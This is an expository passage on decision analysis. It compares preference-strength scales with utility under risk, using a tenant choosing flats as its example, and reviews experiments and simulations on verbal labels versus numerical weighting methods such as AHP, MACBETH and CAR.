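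The model also assumes that the errors are random and that expected utility describes the underlying preferences. If a tenant always gives too little weight to an 80 per cent chance, collecting more choices will only give a more precise estimate of the distorted utility. Hershey and Schoemaker considered random error as an explanation for their own results. They showed that it can bias utilities, but not in the pattern they had observed.

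## Whether preference strength and utility under risk are the same quantity

Using the second tenant's labels to choose between flats and ballots required assuming that her scale of preference strength was also her utility under risk. Her labels describe improvements she would be certain to get, while a standard gamble measures how much risk she would accept. Suppose she has approved her MACBETH scale, which gives flat C a value of 5/9, or about 0.56. An analyst who uses that number in an expected-utility calculation will advise her to give up C for a 60 per cent chance of A. But she might say that she wouldn't give up C for less than a 75 per cent chance.

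The expected-utility axioms don't rule this out, because they concern only her preferences among gambles. The classic statement of the problem is Daniel Ellsberg's 1954 paper, *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*. It distinguishes the utility that economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall used to explain choices without risk from the utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from choices between gambles.

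Von Neumann and Morgenstern caused some of the confusion themselves. They wrote that their utility made it possible to order differences, but added in a footnote that such language served "merely to facilitate the verbal discussion" and was not part of their axioms. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, re-examined these passages partly because misleading statements about the theory kept appearing. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, thinks von Neumann and Morgenstern may have wanted to leave room for a later theory connecting the two kinds of utility.

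### What the difference axioms require

The value function v has axioms of its own. In the standard version, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky published in 1971, a person's difference comparisons must meet five conditions:

- She can compare any two steps, and her comparisons are transitive.
- Reversing two steps reverses their order. If curing the damp is a greater improvement than gaining a balcony, getting the damp back is worse than losing the balcony.
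- If each of two consecutive steps is at least as great as its counterpart in another pair of consecutive steps, the first two together are at least as great as the other two together.
- Inside any step, she can mark off a part equal to any smaller step.
- Enough equal steps, however small, eventually exceed any larger step.

If she meets these conditions, differences in some value function v represent all her comparisons, and v is unique up to a positive linear transformation. The fourth condition fails for four flats, so labels leave many scales possible. *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (Pivato, 2012) gives conditions under which a family of utility functions represents incomplete comparisons.

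Baccelli and Mongin point out that Suppes and Winet treated a change from one option to another as equal to the reverse change, which suits distances better than preferences. *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (Köbberling, 2006) gives simpler and more general axioms, from which the earlier results follow.

A scale that ranks riskless outcomes correctly need not be v. Suppose an analyst scores flats by how much travel time a tenant would trade for lower rent. If the scores are all positive, squaring them keeps their ranking but changes the differences between them. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, believe that many decision analysts don't appreciate how much the interpretation of such scores depends on assumptions about preference strength.

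Although v and u are both unique up to a positive linear transformation, they need not be the same scale. Baccelli and Mongin explain that the uniqueness holds only once the analyst has chosen a formula. If differences in v represent someone's comparisons, ratios of eᵛ represent them equally well. Similarly, the square of expected utility ranks gambles exactly as expected utility does, as long as utilities are positive. We can be certain only that u and v rank the consequences in the same order, so u is some increasing function of v.

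### Risk attitude as the difference between the scales

Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, developed a theory of value functions based on preference differences, and then used these functions to redefine risk attitude. Their *Relative Risk Aversion* (1981) gives the example of someone who finds three oranges for certain as good as an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble gives four oranges on average, so by the usual definition this person is risk averse. But suppose that going from no oranges to three is as great an improvement for them as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in value between none and eight, so the diminishing value of extra oranges fully explains their answer. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral.

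In general, they write u = f(v) and treat the curvature of f as the person's attitude to risk itself. For a quantity x, such as money, the usual measure of risk aversion is r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x). The same expression for v, m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), measures how quickly extra units lose their value. The two are related by

r(x) − m(x) = v′(x) × [−f″(v)/f′(v)].

A person is relatively risk averse where r is greater than m, and relatively risk prone where r is less than m. Someone who judges gambles by their average payout has r = 0 and is risk neutral on the usual measure. But if each extra pound matters less to them than the one before, m is positive, so they are relatively risk prone.

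An analyst can tell without calculus whether someone is relatively risk averse or risk seeking. A tenant accepted a guaranteed travel time of 40 minutes in place of an even chance of 10 or 60. If she also says that cutting the trip from 60 minutes to 35 is as great an improvement as cutting it from 35 to 10, then 35 minutes is her halfway point. She accepted a longer time than that to avoid the gamble, so she is relatively risk averse.

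The next table applies two versions of f to the second tenant's flats. The square root makes her relatively risk averse, and the exponential makes her relatively risk prone. The exponential belongs to a family of functions that David Bell and Howard Raiffa recommended because they keep the relative risk attitude constant along the value scale.

| Flat | v | u = √v | u = (eᵛ − 1)/(e − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
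| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the square root, she should keep flat C rather than enter a ballot with a 60 per cent chance of A, although v favours the ballot. With the exponential, she should give up C even for a 45 per cent chance of A, although her labels had seemed to favour keeping C.

Some of the earlier conclusions would still hold if we knew only whether she is relatively risk averse or relatively risk prone. If she is relatively risk averse, f is concave, and any certain flat that scores higher than a ballot on v also scores higher on u. She should still prefer C to the 45 per cent ballot, and B to an even chance of A or C. If she is relatively risk prone, any ballot that scores higher than a certain flat on v also scores higher on u. Neither rule covers every choice between two ballots.

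Checking gamble answers against labels is an unreliable way to find out whether the scales differ. With the square root, the second tenant would state chances of 94 per cent for B and 75 per cent for C, which fit all her labels even though the scales differ. If the first tenant's values were 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, she would state 89 and 55 per cent. As utilities, those answers make the step from D to C larger than the step from C to B, which contradicts her labels, so the analyst would see a conflict even though the tenant had made no mistake.

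### Whether strength has a meaning without risk

Many economists would object that v measures nothing. Kenneth Arrow, whom Wakker quotes, wrote in 1951 that cardinal utility under certainty was "a meaningless concept anyway". Baccelli and Mongin divide this position into three claims: utility merely represents preferences, preferences merely rank options, and choices merely reveal that ranking. They accept the first claim and argue that one can reject the other two without giving up choice as evidence.

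They don't think gambles provide the evidence needed. In their view, the meaning of a utility difference depends on the axioms used to define the utility, and the axioms for gambles concern attitudes to risk. Luce and Raiffa had made the same argument in 1957, when they listed as a fallacy the belief that utility under risk shows preference strength.

Baccelli and Mongin also reject inferring preference strength from how often people choose each option. One of their reasons is an example that Leonard Savage sent to Luce. A boy can hardly decide between a pony and a plain bicycle, or between the pony and a better bicycle, but he always takes the better bicycle over the plain one. If the frequencies measured differences in utility, two small differences would have to add up to a large one.

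Exchanges under certainty, such as swapping one of two household appliances, are more promising because choosing between two improvements concerns preference strength directly. However, nobody willingly swaps something for a worse thing, so an experimenter would have to force people to choose between two losses. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experiments always impose artificial choices. The analyst can also avoid the problem by asking only about improvements and using the second of the five conditions to infer the order of the losses. But Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had tried this approach.

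For flats, an analyst could ask about money instead. If the tenant would pay £150 a month more for C than for D, but only £40 more for A than for B, curing the damp seems the greater improvement. Dyer and Sarin caution that this works only if the strength of her preference for extra money doesn't depend on which flat she has. The inference could fail if, for example, she needed more money for heating in D.

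The claim that preference strength has no meaning apart from choice is therefore too strong, since choices between exchanges could reveal it in principle. But Dyer and Sarin concede that no observed choice can verify a direct judgement of strength, so an analyst who uses labels to measure how strongly a tenant prefers one flat to another has to rely on what the tenant reports.

### The case for a single scale

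John Harsanyi argued that people's preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly they feel about the outcomes, with no separate attitude to risk. Ellsberg and Fishburn, among others, rejected this because the axioms for preference strength do not involve risk.

*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (Sarin, 1982) identifies a condition someone must accept for their utility under risk to measure preference strength. Suppose a coin flip decides which flat the tenant gets, and heads gives her C. Improving heads from C to B must matter equally to her whether tails gives A or D. She could reasonably disagree, for instance if the danger of getting D made her care more about getting a good flat on heads. According to Dyer and Sarin, neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms nor Savage's require this condition.

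Wakker wants a single scale for a different reason. He compares utility to mass, which became central to physics only when different ways of measuring it gave the same result. He has three objections to keeping u and v apart. First, observed gaps between them may come from measurement error, unstable preferences, differences between methods or distorted probabilities. Second, the two-scale theory still assumes expected utility, which people often violate. Third, he doubts that v can be observed at all.

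Wakker's alternative is rank-dependent utility, which keeps one utility scale and explains the rest of a person's risk attitude by the weights they give to probabilities. These weights depend on how the outcomes rank, and he admits that they can change abruptly when a small change in one outcome alters the ranking. Hoping to find a single scale is a good reason to test for one, but it isn't evidence that such a scale exists.

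The two theories can explain the same answer. If v(C) is 5/9, a tenant who takes probabilities at face value and has u = √v will state a chance of 75 per cent. A tenant whose risk utility equals v, but who weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, will state about 73 per cent. The analyst could separate these explanations by also asking what chance of A is as good as a 50 per cent chance of C, with D as the alternative in both gambles. The first tenant would say 37 per cent and the second about 16 per cent.

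The advice depends on what explains the 75 per cent. If it reflects an attitude to risk that the tenant stands by, she should keep C rather than take a 60 per cent chance of A. If it comes from a distortion of probabilities that she would want to correct, she should enter the ballot, which is worth 0.60 compared with 0.56 for C. In that case, using v as the utility in the expected-utility calculation would have given the right answer.

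### Measuring both scales in the same people

*Strength of preference and risk attitude in utility measurement* (Krzysztofowicz, 1983) is one of the early studies of how utility under risk (u) relates to preference strength (v). The classical studies took answers about gambles at face value, which made gaps between u and v hard to interpret. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville reported in 1983 that different ways of measuring u disagreed with each other as much as u disagreed with v. Krzysztofowicz was later among those who suggested abandoning the expected-utility approach to the question.

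Smidts (1997), in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, measured strength of preference (v) and utility under risk (u) for different price levels in two years. The results ruled out a linear relation between u and v and favoured the exponential one that Bell and Raiffa had proposed. Most respondents were relatively risk prone, but they differed substantially in the direction and degree of their risk attitude. There was no statistically significant change between the two years.

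Probability weighting doesn't easily explain this result. The usual pattern of weighting makes people look more cautious than they are when the chance of winning is above about a third, so it could produce a majority of risk-prone people only if the gambles offered smaller chances.

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, compared judgements of preference strength with risk utilities that probability weighting does not affect. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually about sums of 5,000 French francs (about $830) or more, and excluded three for erratic answers, leaving 47. They first used the trade-off method, in which the probabilities cancel, to find a series of amounts equally spaced in utility for each student. The students then judged preference strength without gambles. For example, they stated what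 amount would be as great an improvement on the second sum in the series as the second was on the first. The table shows the average amounts in francs.

| Utility | Trade-off method | Judged strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows match by design, because the strength questions used the first trade-off step as their reference. None of the other five differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.12 to 0.21), but all go in the same direction, and the gap widens. The last trade-off step is about 1.5 times the first, while the last step in judged strength is almost twice the first. With 47 people and widely scattered answers, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the scales.

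The two scales may also agree because the questions used to build them are similar. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that the trade-off method draws on a sense of preference strength, since each improvement has to offset the same disadvantage. They therefore asked 34 of the students for certainty equivalents, a quite different task. When the gamble offered a one-third chance of the better sum, the resulting utilities agreed with both earlier scales.

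Gambles with a two-thirds chance gave a different utility curve when the analysis assumed expected utility (p = 0.001). On average, students found 13,329 francs as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their highest trade-off amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. Under expected utility, this sum has a utility of 0.67, but its utility on the average trade-off curve is about 0.45. Abdellaoui and colleagues then replaced the probability of two thirds with a weight of 0.51, taken from earlier studies and not fitted to their own data. With this weight, the four sets of utilities no longer differed significantly (p = 0.6).

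They cite a similar result for health. In 1999, Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder compared judgements of preference strength with certainty equivalents for the percentage of time a person suffers from migraine. The two measures agreed once the analysis allowed for probability weighting.

These experiments are good evidence that probability weighting accounts for much of the average gap between the scales, at least for money and migraine. They are weaker evidence about any one person. The French students faced hypothetical sums, and Abdellaoui and colleagues found no significant results for individuals, because their answers were too noisy. Smidts found that some people were relatively risk averse and others relatively risk prone, and such differences can partly cancel out in an average. An analyst advising one tenant would have to ask her gamble questions to learn how her two scales are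 related.

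## Labels and numbers compared in experiments and simulations

Even if preference strength and risk utility are the same quantity, labels and numbers may not measure it equally well. Some researchers have asked people which kind of question is easier to answer. Others have checked whether the answers contradict each other, predict what people choose, or lead a simulated decision maker with known preferences to the right option. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

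In most of these studies, the analyst scores each option on several criteria, gives the criteria weights that add up to 1, and ranks the options by their weighted averages. The scores and the weights can each come from labels or numbers.

### Predicting choices from words and from numbers

Huizingh and Vrolijk gave 180 students in Groningen the task of choosing a room to rent, a problem much like the tenant's. The rooms differed in rent, size, location, type of house and facilities. In the AHP comparisons, 89 students chosen at random used phrases such as "moderately preferred", which the program converted to Saaty's numbers, and the other 91 gave ratios directly. Each student also rated 25 rooms from 0 to 100 and divided 100 points among four rooms. The table shows how well the AHP scores predicted those ratings and allocations.

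| Test | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the student's favourite of 25 rooms | 49% | 51% |
| Picked the student's favourite of four rooms | 53% | 47% |
| Average correlation with the 25 ratings | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Average correlation with the points for four rooms | 0.60 | 0.56 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Huizingh and Vrolijk conclude that using words may be worth a small loss in accuracy. But with about 90 students in each group, the true loss could be larger than the observed one. For the four rooms, the results are compatible with numbers being from 8 percentage points worse to 21 points better than words.

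Some of the loss may also come from converting the words to numbers. Words produced a wider spread of scores than numbers on all five criteria. For example, the best and worst locations were 0.59 apart with words and 0.50 apart with numbers. This suggests that the numbers Saaty assigned to the words exaggerate the differences people mean. The test may also have favoured numbers, because the students gave their ratings and points as numbers.

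Huizingh and Vrolijk also review research on words for probability. In one study, people's interpretations of "very likely" ranged from 30 to 99 per cent. But two studies found that each person was fairly consistent, and a third found that people ranked the phrases in much the same order over time. If the same is true of words for preference strength, the order of one person's labels is fairly reliable.

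### When different methods pick the same option

In the internet experiment on jobs, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had each participant weight the criteria in five ways. One was the AHP with verbal labels, and the other four used numbers. In direct weighting, participants gave each criterion any number they liked. In SMART, they gave the least important criterion 10 points and worked up, while in SWING they gave the most important 100 and worked down. In trade-off weighting, which is unrelated to Wakker and Deneffe's method, they adjusted one feature of an imaginary job until the job was as good as another.

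All five methods ranked the same job first for 281 of the 407 participants (69 per cent). Any two of the numerical methods agreed on the best job for 80 to 86 per cent of participants. The AHP agreed with the numerical methods for 75 to 82 per cent when it converted words to Saaty's numbers, and for 82 to 89 per cent when it used the balanced scale. So with a suitable conversion, the verbal method agreed with the numerical methods about as often as they agreed with each other.

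However, this is a weak test of preference strength. Each participant had only three jobs to choose from and scored them just once, so only the weights could differ between methods. On average, people who used words with Saaty's scale gave their most important criterion nearly four times the weight of the second. The ratio was a little over two with the balanced scale, and between 1.2 and 1.8 with the numerical methods.

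The numbers people gave may also have contained less information than they seemed to. 62 per cent of participants in SWING and 44 per cent in SMART used only multiples of ten. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may have used numbers only to show the order of the criteria. Someone who gives three criteria 100, 80 and 50 points may not mean that the second gap is larger than the first. Choosing a label such as "slightly" at least prompts her to think about the gap.

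Answers given as numbers were not clearly more consistent than answers given in words either. On an index where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 the worst possible inconsistency, people with five criteria averaged 0.29 for trade-off weighting. The two groups using words with the balanced scale averaged 0.22 and 0.33, and the two using Saaty's scale 0.34 and 0.39. High consistency isn't always a good sign, though. The only people whose trade-offs were perfectly consistent, 36 out of 373, treated all their criteria as equally important, which may just have been the quickest way to finish.

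### Who finds which method easier

Whether people find words or numbers easier depends partly on their skills. Fasolo and Bana e Costa (2014), in *Tailoring value elicitation to decision makers' numeracy and fluency*, compared MACBETH with direct rating. People with higher numeracy (the ability to work with numbers) found it easier to express their values by direct rating, while those with higher fluency (the ability to express themselves in words) found MACBETH easier. Averaging over both groups could therefore show no difference between the methods even if nearly everyone found one easier. The experiment measured how easy people found the task, which may not match how accurately they answered.

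The design of the method and its software can matter as much as the choice between words and numbers. In *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, Ishizaka and Siraj (2018) had 145 students and staff at the University of Portsmouth rank five campus coffee shops on six criteria. Each person used commercial software for MACBETH, the AHP or SMART (here with ratings from 0 to 100). Of the 45 people who used MACBETH, 18 found the software easy to use and 22 did not, while 44 of the 50 AHP users and 37 of the 50 SMART users found theirs easy.

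MACBETH's consistency requirement is a more likely reason for its poor result than a dislike of words, because the AHP also attaches a phrase to each point on its scale. MACBETH doesn't calculate any scores until the answers are consistent. The AHP has no such requirement, and only 8 of the 45 AHP users who reported their consistency ratio met the usual limit of 0.1. If the MACBETH users contradicted themselves as often, many of them would have had to revise their answers before they saw a result. Ishizaka and Siraj caution that their experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of its software.

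Danielson and Ekenberg (2015), in *The CAR Method for Using Preference Strength in Multi-criteria Decision Making*, asked 100 people to use CAR, SMART and the AHP on an important decision they were about to make, such as buying a flat or choosing a university course. In CAR, which Danielson and Ekenberg designed, people rank the items and then grade the gap between each item and the next. Seventy-five people found CAR the easiest, 24 chose SMART and one chose the AHP, which 90 people found the hardest. Of the 97 who said which method they would most like to use again, 67 chose CAR.

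In Portsmouth, each person judged one tool on its own, whereas Danielson and Ekenberg's participants compared three, so the AHP can be easy enough to use and still be tedious next to a shorter method. With four criteria and six options, about the size Danielson and Ekenberg asked for, a full AHP analysis takes 66 comparisons. With CAR, the user ranks the criteria and options and then grades 23 gaps.

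### Whether people accept the result

Ishizaka and Siraj also tested whether the tools' rankings matched participants' final preferences. Participants ranked the shops before using the software, saw the software's ranking, and then gave a final ranking. To encourage honest answers, each person received a £10 voucher for whichever of three randomly drawn shops ranked highest. A coin toss decided whether to use the person's first ranking or the software's.

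| Method | People | Software's ranking closer to the final one | First ranking closer to the final one | Agreed with the software's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHP | 50 | 24 | 13 | 35 |
| MACBETH | 45 | 20 | 13 | 31 |
| SMART | 50 | 28 | 12 | 36 |

With each method, about 70 per cent of users agreed with the resulting ranking, even though those who used MACBETH found it harder. Ishizaka and Siraj conclude that all three tools helped. For MACBETH, that conclusion depends on counting some ties as help, such as cases where the two earlier rankings were equally close to the final one. Without those ties, the split is 20 to 13, which chance could easily explain.

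People may also have moved towards the software's ranking simply because they had just seen it. Ishizaka and Siraj suggest testing this with a placebo program that produces random rankings. The vouchers provide little further evidence. Participants could pay up to £1 to exchange a voucher that didn't match their final ranking, but only 9 of the 93 eligible asked to. The others may have agreed with the software or not cared much which shop they got, since one caterer ran all five and charged the same prices.

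### A simulated expert guided only by words

In a simulation, the researcher knows the right answer. Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana simulated an expert who uses the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to choose among three options worth 62.5, 25 and 10. The expert compares each pair, sometimes misjudging it. Each comparison has 18 possible answers, so there are 5,832 possible sets of three answers. The program calculates how likely each set is and which option it would lead the expert to choose, and from these finds the average value of the expert's choice.

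In one version, the expert knows which numbers the program uses. In the other, the expert sees only words and interprets them as Saaty's numbers, while the program converts them to numbers with the balanced or power scale. The table gives the average value of the chosen option over 11 levels of expertise. The consistency check discards sets of answers with a consistency ratio of 0.1 or more.

| Conversion | Consistency check | Expert knows the numbers | Expert sees only words |
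|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| Balanced | Yes | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| Power | No | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Power | Yes | 55.7 | 56.9 |

Relying on words reduced performance in only one of the four cases, and by less than 1 per cent. The largest loss at any single level of expertise was about 3 per cent, from 54.4 to 52.6. Performance improved in the other three cases, which Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana call counterintuitive. They say the mismatch between the two sets of numbers happened to push the answers towards the best option. The largest gain came mostly from an expert who knew almost nothing and chose nearly at random.

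The simulation probably understates how much accuracy is lost by using words. Its simulated expert gives each word one fixed meaning, while real people differ in what they mean by a word and may change its meaning between comparisons. The best option was also worth two and a half times as much as the next, so the scores could be far from the true values and still put it first. The result is therefore relevant to choosing the best option but provides little evidence about measuring how much better it is.

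### How often a ranking is enough

If a ranking alone usually leads to the right choice, neither labels nor numbers have much to add. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, tested three formulas that turn a ranking of the criteria into weights. All three were surprisingly good at finding the best option. The most accurate was the rank order centroid, which is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With N criteria, the one ranked i-th gets

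wᵢ = (1/N) × [1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N].

Three criteria get weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, however close in importance the decision maker thinks they are.

CAR adjusts the weights to reflect the gaps. Each grade of strength counts as one step on a ruler, with the most important criterion at position 1 and the least important at position Q. A criterion at position p gets a weight proportional to

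1/p + (Q + 1 − p)/Q.

Suppose a tenant ranks travel time first, damp second and the balcony third. If damp is one step below travel time and the balcony is three steps below damp, the positions are 1, 2 and 5, and the weights are 0.54, 0.35 and 0.11. If the gaps are instead three steps and one step, the weights are 0.66, 0.21 and 0.13. The formula treats all steps as equal, so CAR, like the AHP and MACBETH, adds information that the labels don't contain.

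Danielson and Ekenberg compared these methods in 1.6 million simulated decisions. For each decision, a program draws a set of "true" weights and scores at random and finds the best option. It then works out what a person with those preferences would report under each method, converts the report back into weights and scores, and checks whether the same option comes first. The table shows how often it does. In the ranking column, the program knows only the order of the criteria and the order of the options on each criterion.

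| Criteria | Options | Ranking only | AHP | Ranking with graded gaps (CAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 87.7% | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 78.2% | 82.5% | 85.8% |
| 9 | 6 | 81.3% | 79.2% | 86.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 77.6% | 81.0% | 82.7% |

Averaged over the eight reported combinations, a ranking alone identified the best option 81 per cent of the time, and a ranking with graded gaps did so 87 per cent of the time, with almost a third fewer mistakes. The AHP also averaged 81 per cent, although it requires many more judgements.

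These figures depend on how the program draws the true weights. It can make every set of weights that adds up to 1 equally likely, or it can draw a separate number between 0 and 1 for each criterion and divide each by the total, which makes very unequal weights rarer. With two criteria, the larger weight averages 0.75 under the first method and exceeds 0.9 in 20 per cent of draws, compared with 0.69 and 11 per cent under the second.

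The rank order centroid also gives the larger of two weights a value of 0.75. For any number of criteria, it exactly matches the average of the first approach, so a simulation that draws weights this way is biased towards it. Danielson and Ekenberg point out that Barron and Barrett's simulation drew weights this way. Danielson and Ekenberg themselves used an equal mix of the two approaches because nobody knows which is closer to how people think.

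*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tested eight formulas against a large sample of weights that people had given in real decisions. The sum reciprocal formula came closest on average. It is the CAR formula with one step between each pair of neighbouring criteria. For three criteria, it gives weights of 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, which are more even than those of the rank order centroid.

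In the experiment on jobs, weights based only on each person's ranking of the criteria put the same job first as a numerical method did for 76 to 78 per cent of people. Two numerical methods agreed with each other for only 80 to 86 per cent, so replacing the numbers with a ranking lowered agreement by just a few percentage points.

### Adding mistakes to the simulations

In the results above, Danielson and Ekenberg's simulated decision makers report their preferences almost perfectly. In another version, with nine criteria and six options, the program randomly raised or lowered each weight by up to 10 per cent before working out the answers. The success rate fell from 81.3 to 76.3 per cent for a ranking alone, from 86.6 to 79.7 for graded gaps, and from 79.2 to 67.1 for the AHP. The advantage of graded gaps over a ranking alone shrank from 5.3 points to 3.4.

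An error of 10 per cent is small compared with the instability that Butler and colleagues found when people graded the same pair of lotteries twice. Grades might therefore add less for real people than the simulations suggest, although careless people would also make mistakes in their rankings.

Numerical judgements can also be useful despite errors. Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, simulated people whose judgements were right on average but varied at random, and found conditions in which numerical ratios led to better decisions than rankings. However, the assumption that errors average out favours numbers, because standard gambles often bias answers in one direction and Saaty's conversion tends to exaggerate differences.

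### No direct test against standard gambles

Apparently no one has published an experiment that compares the same people's labels and standard-gamble answers for the same consequences. Abdellaoui and colleagues compared preference strength with risk utility in the same students, but the students stated sums of money instead of choosing labels. Butler and colleagues used labels for preferences between lotteries, not between the prizes. Huizingh and Vrolijk compared words with numbers, but neither group of respondents answered questions about risk.

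Combining these studies can't replace a direct test of labels against standard gambles. Suppose labels and gambles each had a correlation of 0.6 with people's ratings, about what Huizingh and Vrolijk found for words. The correlation between labels and gambles could be anything from −0.28 to 1. The existing studies show that words and numbers often lead to the same choice when there is no risk, but an analyst can't use them to work out how often a tenant's labels would correctly predict which ballots she would accept.

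A direct test of whether labels agree with gambles should count only the comparisons that the ranking of consequences doesn't already settle. If labels and gambles rank ten consequences the same way, they must agree on 450 of the 990 comparisons between improvements, even if they have nothing else in common. That leaves 540, from which the experimenter should also drop pairs of improvements with the same label. Each person should answer both kinds of question twice, because labels can't be expected to match gambles more closely than either method's answers match when the questions are repeated.

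### The methods side by side

The table shows what each method requires for ten consequences. For the gamble and trade-off methods, it counts final answers, and each answer may take several choices to find.

| Method | Form of answer | Questions | Main assumption | Typical error | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which is better | Up to 45 | Preferences don't form a cycle | A reversed pair | A cycle, or a repeated question |
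| Labels used only for their order | Direction and grade | Up to 45 | A higher grade always means a greater improvement | A word changes its meaning | The linear program, or a direct comparison of two improvements |
| MACBETH | Direction and grade, then adjustments to the scale | 9 to 45, plus adjustments | The person can judge the sizes of the steps | Accepting the program's spacing without thought | Asking about the sizes before showing the scores |
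| CAR | Ranking, then graded gaps between neighbours | 9 gaps, plus the ranking | All steps are equal | Gaps of the same grade differ in size | Comparing two gaps with the same grade |
| AHP with words | Direction and phrase | Up to 45 | Each phrase means a fixed ratio | Exaggerated differences | Trying another conversion |
| Direct rating | Points from 0 to 100 | 8 | Points measure preference strength | Round numbers that show only the order | Asking whether equal gaps in points feel equal |
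| Probability equivalence | A probability | 8 | Expected utility | Utilities too high because of caution | Asking the matching certainty equivalence question |
| Certainty equivalence | A sure amount | 8 | Expected utility, and consequences that vary smoothly | Distorted probabilities | Repeating with a different probability |
| Trade-off method | An amount that makes two gambles equal | 9 | Probability weights stay the same across questions | An early mistake carries forward | Repeating an early question |
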